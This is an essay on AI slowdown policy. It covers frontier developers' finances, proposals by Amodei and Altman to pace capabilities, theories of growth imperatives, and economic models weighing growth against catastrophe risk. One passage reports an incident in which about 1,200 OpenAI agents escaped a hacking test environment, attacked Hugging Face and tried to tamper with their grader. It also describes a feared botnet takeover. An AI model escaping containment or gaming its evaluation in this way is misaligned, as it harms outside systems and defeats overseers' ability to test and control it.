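# AI slowdown policy and the dependence of firms and states on growth

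## What would be slowed and who depends on growth

A slowdown policy is any rule or agreement meant to delay advances in the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals are for a pause, a temporary stop to work that improves capabilities. Others are for pacing, continued development at a deliberately reduced speed. Both concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

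In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Many industry leaders disagreed, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves called for slower progress.

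Frontier developers have raised very large sums on the promise of rapid progress, and governments have come to count on the growth that the resulting investment brings. A firm or state is growth-dependent if it would suffer serious loss once its income stopped growing. If the main actors are growth-dependent, a slowdown might not last even if everyone who agreed to it was sincere.

### How a frontier developer earns and raises money

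A frontier developer earns most of its revenue from inference, which means running a finished model for users. Many business customers pay by the token, a small unit of the text, code or images that a model reads and writes, while individuals can pay a monthly subscription. The developer's largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses to build and run models.

The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. A company must publish this prospectus before it sells shares to the American public. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times that of the same months of 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion,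 but over the full six months it had an operating loss of $693 million.

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become worth more to their holders, and accounting rules make the company record the increase as a loss. This charge and similar ones came to $72.4 billion, so most of the net loss reflects rising expectations for the company and took no cash out of it.

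Anthropic is counting on more growth to pay for the compute it has agreed to buy. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the half-year, or 55 per cent of revenue, down from 201 per cent a year earlier. It must book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. The Indian Express, in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, cites a New York Times tally that puts the agreements at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Spread evenly, that would be about $80 billion a year, roughly four and a half times the rate at which Anthropic spent on compute in early 2026 and well above its annualised second-quarter revenue of $46 billion.

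To cover the gap between present income and future bills, developers sell shares, borrow, or lease equipment instead of buying it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion that Anthropic has raised and $131 billion that it still holds. Before the listing some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, as Reuters found and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) relayed. Even the lower figure is about 32 times the second quarter's revenue at an annual rate. (The listing has since gone ahead at about that value, if Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan and hostile commentary, has it right.)

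Firms other than the developer also depend on growth. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. These suppliers bear much of the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips), and they too must finance it. According to Khaleej Times, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares, and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers.

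### Four possible targets

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a Substack post by felipecalerof, divides what a rule could slow into deployment, training, research and development, and compute infrastructure. A slightly different division into capability research, the release of new models, the use of existing models, and the building of chips and data centres suits the economic question better, because each part supports a different income.

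Capability research means the training and experiments that make models more capable. It brings in no money while it is under way, but it supports expected future profit and therefore the price at which a developer can sell its shares. felipecalerof estimates that a model's final training run takes only about 10 per cent of the compute used in research and development, so a cap on large training runs alone would leave most of this work untouched. A growing part of the work is using AI to build better AI, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic puts this at the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get there. If that reading is correct, a limit on such research would affect what investors believe they are paying for.

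A developer could also continue research but hold back the release of new models. Releases bring new sales from customers who want abilities that older models lack. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep newly developed capabilities from the public, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The more capable model would still exist inside the company, with whatever risks it poses there.

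Current sales depend on the use of existing models. Sales can grow fast even without new customers. For every $100 that Anthropic's customers paid a year earlier, the same group was paying about $900 by September 2026, after accounting for those who left. That growth reflects both wider use of older models and the appeal of newer ones, so it cannot be used to estimate how much revenue a halt to releases would cost. The usual proposal for slowing use is a tax on each token. felipecalerof objects that a flat tax would fall as heavily on harmless uses as on harmful ones, and that catastrophic risks come mostly from more capable models, not more widely used ones. He would reserve a deployment tax for addressing unemployment and apply it only to models above a set level of capability.

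Limits on building chips and data centres would affect a different group of firms: the chip makers, builders, equipment suppliers and power companies whose income comes from orders. National accounts count such construction as investment when it happens, whether or not the finished data centre ever earns a profit, so these limits would affect a government's growth figures for the current year more directly than limits on other targets. They would also be the least selective, since a moratorium on data centres would restrict everyday use of AI as much as research.

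The four are hard to separate in practice. The same chips can serve research or customers, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express notes that, from outside, a data centre training its successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Limiting one activity also leaves progress elsewhere to accumulate. If a rule stops large training runs for six months, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so when the rule ends, the same money buys a much larger advance than before. felipecalerof calls this stored-up advance an overhang and argues that a short pause may gain little time, because progress afterwards runs faster than it would have done. The longer the overhang grows, felipecalerof adds, the more a developer can gain by breaking the rule.

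### Amodei's essay and Altman's reply

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. The second is an incident in July, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on computers without step-by-step instructions) escaped their test environment during a test of hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. A rule that covered only releases would therefore not have prevented the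 incident. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
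2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs help from governments, because American antitrust law may treat a pact among competitors to go slower as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei asks for a waiver.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

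Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, whereas current models are far better to study. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, developers would spend the time on alignment (getting models to behave as their makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them), testing, and the quality of their own operations. Training and technical progress would continue.

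Amodei grants in the essay that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make the risks worse, but he also holds that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The second claim is plausible for relative position, because no competitor falls behind if all slow equally. It does not address what would happen to the income of the industry as a whole, which investors have paid for as well as relative position.

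Concern about China limits how far Amodei would slow AI. He writes that refraining from building it may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. According to The New Indian Express, his essay describes four rising levels of possible coordination with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, alongside tighter controls on chip exports. Amodei calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable in a sequel published at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and asks for legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He objects that Amodei does not establish which capabilities the lead would concern, how large it would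 be, or how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared and promised the same access for evaluators. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote, in a post that the Hindustan Times quoted in *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. Progress would stay rapid, but slower than it could be, because evaluations, monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to go ahead) take time and resources, which he said were worth spending. OpenAI now prepares safety cases before some of the training runs that it expects to raise capabilities most, whereas older safety frameworks dealt mainly with finished models. Unlike Amodei, Altman saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting.

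Both proposals therefore mainly affect capability research and let customers keep using the models they have. Expected future profit is the income most directly at risk.

### The incompatibility argument

Some critics doubt that companies in this position can slow down at all. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. A more general version of this doubt covers governments too. Its conclusion is that no slowdown large enough to matter will last, which a person could accept and still think a slowdown desirable. The argument has four premises.

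1. Investors finance AI firms on the expectation of rapid progress. Prospectuses, valuations and long-term compute contracts bear on this. Anthropic has told investors of a potential market of more than $30 trillion, a figure that Karpf cites in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. David Hsu of the Wharton School, whom CBS News quotes in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, describes the company as asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while it admits that capability could outpace safety. The evidence has to separate two conditions, however. A firm whose shares would fall if progress slowed is not necessarily a firm that would run out of money, and Anthropic holds $131 billion.

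2. States rely on the growth that follows. National accounts can show how much of a country's growth comes from AI investment, and tax receipts and household spending can show who else benefits. What officials say when they refuse a slowdown is weaker evidence, because they may have other reasons. President Trump rejected a significant slowdown on the ground that the United States could not surrender its lead over China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. That reason would stand even if AI added nothing to growth.

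3. A slowdown cuts both the firms' prospects and the states' growth. Share prices around the announcement of a slowdown give one measure of the expected loss, and economic models give estimates that depend on their assumptions. The answer should differ with the target, since a cap on research leaves current sales alone and a ban on new data centres does not. Some opponents of pacing in effect deny this premise for the leading firms. The investor Michael Burry thinks that slower development would protect incumbents from competition that is "coming up fast", and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that heavy regulation would strangle new companies and leave established ones better off. If they are right, the losses fall on challengers and suppliers.

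4. Those who lose enough will block the slowdown, evade it or abandon it. Here the evidence is conduct: what firms did when safety called for delay, what governments did when restraint threatened growth, and what happened when earlier societies tried to restrain profitable technologies. Models of racing, in which each developer goes at full speed because a rival might otherwise get ahead, show under what conditions breaking an agreement pays. Altman's statement that pacing is worth its cost counts for less than what OpenAI does once the cost arrives. Much hangs on the word "enough", because firms and governments put up with some losses all the time, and the premise needs a loss large enough that they would rather break the rule than bear it.

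## Whether firms and states have to grow

The incompatibility argument is stronger if firms and states need growth than if they only prefer it, because owners and governments can give up a preference when the danger is great enough.

A growth imperative is a mechanism that forces a firm or state to pursue growth. In *Fear of stagnation?*, Richters and Siemoneit (2017) reviewed the mechanisms that economists have proposed. They counted a mechanism as an imperative only if outside conditions compel the firm or state to increase its economic efforts to avoid "existential consequences" such as revenue too low to cover its costs. They called weaker pressures growth drivers.

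*Defining growth dependence* (Janischewski, Bohnenberger and colleagues, 2026) calls a system growth-dependent if it needs growth in some economic measure to keep performing the functions that matter for human well-being. The measure might be a company's revenue or a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services it produces. A slowdown policy does not act directly on either. A developer's revenue, for example, can keep rising for a time while its models stay the same. The definition also excludes harm that occurs only during the transition from growth to no growth, so a firm can suffer a serious loss when its income stops growing and still not count as growth-dependent.

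### Competition through new technology

In the textbook case of perfect competition, many firms sell the same good and use the same techniques. A firm that covers its costs and gives its owner a living can stay the same size indefinitely.

Karl Marx argued that competition forces every capitalist to keep enlarging his capital just to preserve it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter agreed that firms must accumulate capital but thought Marx had not shown why. He attributed it to innovation. When one firm develops a cheaper process or a better product, customers switch to that firm. Its rivals' revenue falls while many of their costs remain, so they must invest in the new technique or leave the market, and those that catch up face the same pressure at the next innovation.

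Richters and Siemoneit accept this as a true imperative for firms. The ecological economist Philip Lawn objects that a firm needs profit, which it can raise without selling more by cutting costs or improving quality. Richters and Siemoneit agree that this is so in a market where technology doesn't change, but they argue that constant innovation requires ever more investment, and that the few firms that survive without growing mostly operate in niche markets.

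Frontier developers fit Schumpeter's description well, since each must pay for a better model or risk losing customers to a rival that has one. Because this pressure comes from other developers, a limit that bound competing developers at once would relieve the pressure they put on each other, though not the pressure from developers outside the rule. Competition therefore explains why a single company finds it hard to slow down alone, but it gives much less reason to think that all of them could not slow down together.

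### Interest on debt

According to another family of theories, money itself creates the need to grow. In the simplest version, borrowers owe interest on top of what they borrowed, so debt must grow exponentially and the economy must grow to service it. This argument fails if lenders spend the interest, because the money then returns to firms as revenue, which they can use to pay the next instalment.

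The Swiss economist Mathias Binswanger gives a more careful version of the argument in *Is there a growth imperative in capitalist economies?* (2009), which models an economy where all money is bank credit and production takes time.

1. Firms borrow to pay wages and other costs now, and sell the output later.
2. If the economy never grows, buyers have only what firms paid out earlier, so firms as a group can at best recover their costs.
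3. Banks collect interest and do not spend all of it. They keep part as equity, the capital that protects a bank against losses on its loans. Firms as a group now receive less than they paid out.
4. If borrowing grows every year, this year's larger spending buys goods that firms made at last year's lower cost, and the difference allows them a profit.

If growth falls below some positive rate, firms therefore make losses and begin to close, and the economy spirals downward. The 2009 model puts that rate at 0.45 per cent a year. Hans Christoph Binswanger, Mathias's father, estimated it at 1.8 per cent in *The Growth Spiral* (2013). Both figures come from models, and nobody has measured such a threshold.

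Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his theory of growth, denied that capitalism needs growth. In an interview that Harper's Magazine quoted in 2008, he said that nothing intrinsic to the system prevents it from existing happily in a stationary state. In standard growth theories, people choose how much to consume now and how much to invest for later, and they may choose to invest only enough to replace what wears out. But these theories usually assume that money has no lasting effect on production, which rules out Binswanger's mechanism. The ecological economists Tim Jackson and Peter Victor offer a better reply. Their 2015 model includes credit and positive interest rates, and its economy can still remain stationary.

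Firms can pay interest without growing. Suppose they pay households $100 a year in wages and owe them $1,000 at 5 per cent interest, so households receive $150 a year. Households save a fifth of that income, or $30, but they also spend 3 per cent of their $1,000 in wealth each year, which is also $30. Their total spending is therefore $150, which lets firms pay the same wages and interest the next year while their debt stays at $1,000.

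If households instead spend only 1 per cent of their wealth, their total spending falls to $130, and firms must borrow to cover a $20 shortfall. The same shortfall recurs every year after that. In general, if households save a share *s* of their income, spend a share *c* of their wealth and earn interest at rate *r*, this economy stabilises only if *c* is greater than *s* times *r*. With the numbers above, *c* has to exceed 1 per cent. Richters and Siemoneit report the same relation for four published models, including Jackson and Victor's, in which a higher interest rate means that people must spend more out of their wealth.

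The models with a growth imperative therefore differ from those without one in their assumptions about saving. An economy can remain stationary if some people's spending out of wealth offsets other people's saving out of income, but not if anyone accumulates money without limit, as banks do in Binswanger's model. Richters and Siemoneit object that a bank needs more equity only when it lends more, so banks in a stationary economy would have no reason to keep adding to it. Binswanger (2015) answered two earlier critics by noting that their versions of the model also produced an imperative, which he took as a sign that the result is robust. This agreement cannot settle whether growth is necessary if all the versions treat banks' equity the same way.

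The objection about equity seems right, though interest could still cause instability where wealth is very unequal and the rich keep saving. Binswanger's threshold, even if correct, applies to a whole economy, so a country growing at 2 per cent could lose a good deal of AI investment before its growth fell below 0.45 per cent.

### The returns that shareholders require

A company can give its shareholders the return they expect without growing. Richters and Siemoneit show this by separating two meanings of profit. Accounting profit is revenue minus all costs, including interest and the wear on equipment. A company can pay out all of it every year and stay the same size. Economic profit also subtracts what the owners could have earned elsewhere with their money and time. If economic profit is zero, the owners still earn a normal return and have no reason to leave.

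Shareholders who paid for expected growth lose money if investors stop expecting it. A share's price equals next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which they expect the dividend to grow for ever. If next year's dividend is $10 and investors require a return of 10 per cent, the share is worth $100 with no expected growth and $200 with expected growth of 5 per cent a year. If investors stop expecting that growth, whoever holds the share loses $100. The company can carry on, and the next buyer, who pays $100, still earns 10 per cent.

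Anthropic's shareholders paid prices that assumed a lot of growth, so they would lose heavily in a lasting slowdown and have a motive to resist one, but their loss alone would not close the company. Janischewski and colleagues point out that falling expectations can set off a chain of bankruptcies, and that financial stability may return once investors have adjusted. They would not call a system that recovers this way growth-dependent. That distinction is of limited help to a slowdown policy, which has to stay in force while investors adjust.

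A company that cannot cover its costs from current revenue is in more danger, because the new money it needs may come only from people who expect growth. Myron Gordon and Jeffrey Rosenthal argued in 2003 that every firm faces a similar danger. In their model, profits fluctuate, and a firm that does not grow will eventually have a run of bad years that exhausts its capital. Richters and Siemoneit reject the model because it fixes the rates at which a firm invests and pays its owners, whereas real managers cut both in bad years. An AI developer that has committed to buying compute years ahead has less room to make such cuts.

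### What states need growth for

The best argument that states have to grow concerns employment. If output per hour of work rises by 1.5 per cent a year while total output stays the same, the economy needs about 14 per cent fewer hours of work after ten years. Unless everyone works shorter hours, some people lose their jobs, stop paying income tax and social contributions, and start to draw benefits. According to Janischewski and colleagues, econometric studies find that unemployment tends to rise when growth is zero. Richters and Siemoneit conclude that states depend on full employment, and on growth only because they seem to have no other way to achieve it.

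An AI slowdown would reduce growth, but it might also reduce the number of jobs that growth has to replace, because AI may itself replace workers. Richters and Siemoneit describe a similar circle in innovation policy, where governments promote new technology to create jobs and the firms that buy it use it to replace labour. If AI mainly replaces workers, a treasury may lose little from a slowdown. It would lose more if AI mainly makes workers more productive in jobs they keep, or if many people work on building data centres.

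The interest rate and the rate of GDP growth help determine whether public debt rises relative to GDP. Suppose a government owes the equivalent of one year's GDP, pays 3 per cent interest on it, and balances the rest of its budget. The ratio of debt to GDP falls by about one percentage point a year if GDP grows by 4 per cent a year in current prices, and rises by about one point if GDP grows by only 2 per cent. The government could stop the rise by raising taxes or cutting spending enough to run a surplus, before interest, of about 1 per cent of GDP. A legal ceiling on debt, such as Germany's, can force it to do so. But Janischewski and colleagues know of no systematic study showing that public finance in general depends on growth.

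Pensions and health care are harder to sustain without growth, because their costs rise even when the economy doesn't grow. People live longer, have fewer children and expect new treatments. Pension schemes that pay retirees out of investment returns are more likely to depend on growth than schemes that pay them out of current workers' contributions.

Political legitimacy is a weaker case. In 1972 the economist Henry Wallich called growth a substitute for equality of income, since it lets a government improve some people's position without taking from others. Western governments in the Cold War also saw growth as a contest with the Soviet Union that they had to win. Binswanger's lecture slides, *Is There a Growth Imperative in Modern Economies?*, still list keeping pace with other countries among the traditional arguments for growth. These are strong motives for politicians who want re-election,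 but they are growth drivers in Richters and Siemoneit's sense, because a government can still pay its bills if it disappoints its voters.

### The post-growth position on AI

If growth is partly a product of institutions, one answer is to change those institutions. Post-growth views reject GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries and replace it with human well-being, equality and environmental sustainability. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues apply these views to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). They argue that alignment is also an economic problem, because an economy that is not aligned with human well-being is unlikely to produce AI that is.

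This is plausible as a claim about developers. O'Neill and colleagues write that competition, profit and speed conflict with safety, and Amodei concedes much the same about commercial incentives. But O'Neill and colleagues also claim that building very capable AI in a growth-oriented economy amounts to "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", which it might then pursue in ways that harm humanity. This is much less convincing. Developers train models to predict text, to satisfy the people or programs that grade their answers, and to complete tasks, and none of these objectives involves GDP. A company's need for revenue surely affects which tasks it chooses, but O'Neill and colleagues present no experiment in which a model acquired the goal of growth this way.

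They propose many reforms, of which three bear most directly on the pace of AI.

- Governments and other bodies would treat AI as a global commons, a resource that people manage together, with rules for data, energy and compute at several levels. The rules could include caps on the electricity that data centres use, or budgets for compute.
- The leading AI companies would become non-profit organisations under collective ownership. Alternatively, states would take over AI development, singly or through a joint institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.
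- Developers would favour specialised tools that people use for particular problems over agents that make decisions on their own. The example they give is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins.

Collective ownership would remove the shareholders' claim on future growth, but publicly owned laboratories in competing countries could still race as hard as private ones. In support of public control, O'Neill and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, on the folly of leaving the atomic bomb to a company like Uber. But the US government hurried to build the bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first.

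The reforms would also take far longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from a slowdown. O'Neill and colleagues give no timetable for changing the ownership of the largest technology companies, let alone the purpose of the economy. Their comparison with climate change is discouraging, since, as they observe, societies have long known they should stop burning fossil fuels and have not done so. Some of the measures do not have to wait for the rest. A government could limit compute or restrict autonomous agents under present ownership, and Richters and Siemoneit likewise suggest that direct limits on resource use might be enough to counter the growth imperatives they identify. But the urgent part of the programme would then be ordinary regulation, which would have to work while firms and states still depend on growth.

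Slower growth also has costs for the poor, which O'Neill and colleagues do not weigh. They argue against growth in wealthy countries, where they hold that extra income adds little to well-being once people have met their needs. Yet people in poor countries sell goods to rich ones, receive investment from them and benefit from medicines developed there. The economist Raghuram Rajan has argued that less skilled workers in rich countries need more growth than before to stay in work, so they might be among the first to suffer without it. O'Neill and colleagues favour a good deal of redistribution, which could make up for some of these losses, but a slowdown could begin before it was in place.

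How much the poor would lose from a delay depends on how much growth AI would bring them and how long the delay lasts. One study that O'Neill and colleagues cite expects AI to add only marginally to global GDP while widening the gap between countries, in which case poor countries would lose little. If AI would instead bring explosive growth, they would lose much more. Suppose AI would raise growth in a poor country from 2 to 4 per cent a year. A two-year delay would leave incomes about 4 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and a twenty-year delay would leave them about a third lower. On these assumptions, the poor would lose far less from a short slowdown than from giving up growth permanently, though losing 4 per cent is still serious for a family that can barely feed itself.

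## Economic models that weigh growth against catastrophe

Some economists have asked whether slower AI progress would be worth the lost growth, leaving aside whether firms and states could withstand the slowdown. Their models assume a social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses for all of society and has no rivals. In these models, AI raises consumption but also brings a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. The figures below depend on assumptions about growth, risk and preferences, and do not measure the actual danger.

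### How much risk extra consumption is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built the simplest of these models. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, considers an AI that raises consumption at a rate *g* for each year of use and has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years to use it. One more year adds a fraction *g* to everybody's consumption from then on, and with probability *δ* it costs everybody their lives. If *v* is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption, the planner should continue as long as *δ* times *v* is less than *g*, and stop when

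*v* = *g* / *δ*.

Economists estimate the value of life from choices such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. Jones uses a typical American figure of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 6 today.

The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures curvature with a number *γ*. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has an upper limit.

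If AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and the hazard is 1 per cent a year, the planner should stop when *v* reaches 10. Jones calls his hazard figures "completely made up", but they illustrate how the model works.

1. With logarithmic utility, *v* equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, which means that consumption has grown about 55-fold.
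2. At 10 per cent a year, this takes 40 years.
3. The chance of surviving 40 years at a hazard of 1 per cent is *e* to the power −0.4, or 67 per cent. The planner therefore accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction.

When *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. That takes four and a half years, and the planner accepts a 4 per cent risk.

If the hazard is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature. The break-even hazard is 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7 per cent a year. If AI raised consumption by only 2 per cent a year, the break-even hazard would be about 0.3 per cent a year.

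In this model all the growth and risk arrive at once, so it can show how much AI to use but not how fast to develop it. Developing AI at half the pace would halve the risk in each year but double the number of years, so the total risk would be the same. A slowdown helps only if it makes each step safer, for instance by giving researchers time to fix problems. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

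### How cautious the planner should be

In Jones's second model, the planner makes a single choice between adopting AI, which carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Consumption grows by 10 per cent a year with AI and 2 per cent without. The planner accepts a risk of up to 35 per cent when utility is nearly logarithmic and up to 4.9 per cent when *γ* is 2. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption immediately would raise the limit for a *γ* of 2 only to 7.1 per cent, because of the ceiling on well-being.

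Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrive at much lower limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where "p(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They compare an economy that grows by 1.75 per cent a year with one that grows much faster because AI has taken over the main decisions. In their preferred case, they assume growth of 30 per cent with AI, a curvature of 1.5, and a discount rate (the rate at which the planner gives less weight to later years) of 3 per cent.

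- If extinction could come only at the moment of takeover, the planner would accept a risk of at most 0.28 per cent.
- If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept it only if it came at least 196 years after takeover.
- If the hazard kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never accept AI.

With logarithmic utility, the first limit rises to 45 per cent.

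The 0.28 per cent limit depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set well-being to zero at the subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a curvature of 1.5, people would already have more than 99 per cent of the greatest possible well-being, so growth could add almost nothing to it. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones values it at 6. With Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but Jones's value of life, the limit rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. I trust the higher figure more because it is based on choices people make about danger.

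Even a planner who would accept a risk of up to 16 per cent might not be justified in going ahead. According to Growiec and Prettner, industry leaders including Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned probabilities of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews, which is near or above that limit.

The same reasoning can be used to estimate what safety is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. These figures are the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely. The sensible amount to spend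 also depends on how much risk the money removes, and could be far smaller.

### Longer lives and deaths during a delay

AI might also cure diseases. If it halved the yearly death rate in Jones's second model from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. With *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because extra years of life count in full, whereas extra consumption soon adds little as well-being nears its ceiling.

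Jones's planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people find extinction worse, which would lower the limits on acceptable risk. One reason is that extinction also prevents all future lives. Yet when Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. That result comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. Future generations would lose very little if AI arrived two years later, so concern for them favours a short delay that makes AI safer.

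People alive now can lose much more by waiting, because about 60 million people die each year and some of them might have lived much longer if AI had improved medicine sooner. These deaths are central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose an average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would let people live about 1,400 years. Building it would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years.

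This figure, too, compares AI with no AI. When delay is possible, another year of waiting helps existing people only if it lowers the risk by more than roughly the share of them who die in that year, a little under 1 per cent. Bostrom concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course is to reach very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. His argument depends on AI greatly extending lives soon after it arrives. If medical progress still took decades of trials, a short delay would postpone it, but fewer people would live to benefit with or without the delay.

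Jones's second model can also be used to assess a short delay, although he does not do so. Suppose adopting AI today carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction, and waiting two years postpones all its benefits by two years. The table shows the level the risk must fall below for the wait to be worthwhile.

| Curvature of utility | AI raises consumption only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
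| Logarithmic | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

Even a planner who values growth highly and expects much longer lives would therefore wait two years if that cut the risk by about two percentage points. Nobody knows whether two years of safety work would reduce it that much.

### Waiting in order to learn

A delay can also give people time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If one happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back.

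In their numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster will ever come is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. The planner lets the least dangerous sectors adopt the new technology first and the others follow as the probability falls. If a disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage is between one and five times what they produce.

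In the model, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent, the optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, the optimal time is almost 60 years. The faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage it can do grows as it improves. At the model's discount rate of 4 per cent, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year is worth about 71 times its first-year amount, and one that grows by 3.8 per cent is worth 500 times. Waiting loses only the extra output that the new technology would have produced in the meantime.

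That 60-year figure depends heavily on setting the growth rate just below the discount rate. The pattern reverses when potential damage is small compared with a sector's output, and faster improvement then justifies faster adoption. If every sector could switch back, the planner would have no reason to wait.

The new technology in this model improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. The model is therefore a more direct argument for caution in deploying AI than for the slower capability research that Amodei and Altman propose. It also assumes that society learns about harms equally fast whether many sectors use the technology or none do. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning. The economist Joshua Gans makes that case in a commentary that Business & Finance reprinted, arguing for small experiments that would expose harms while the damage can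 still be limited.

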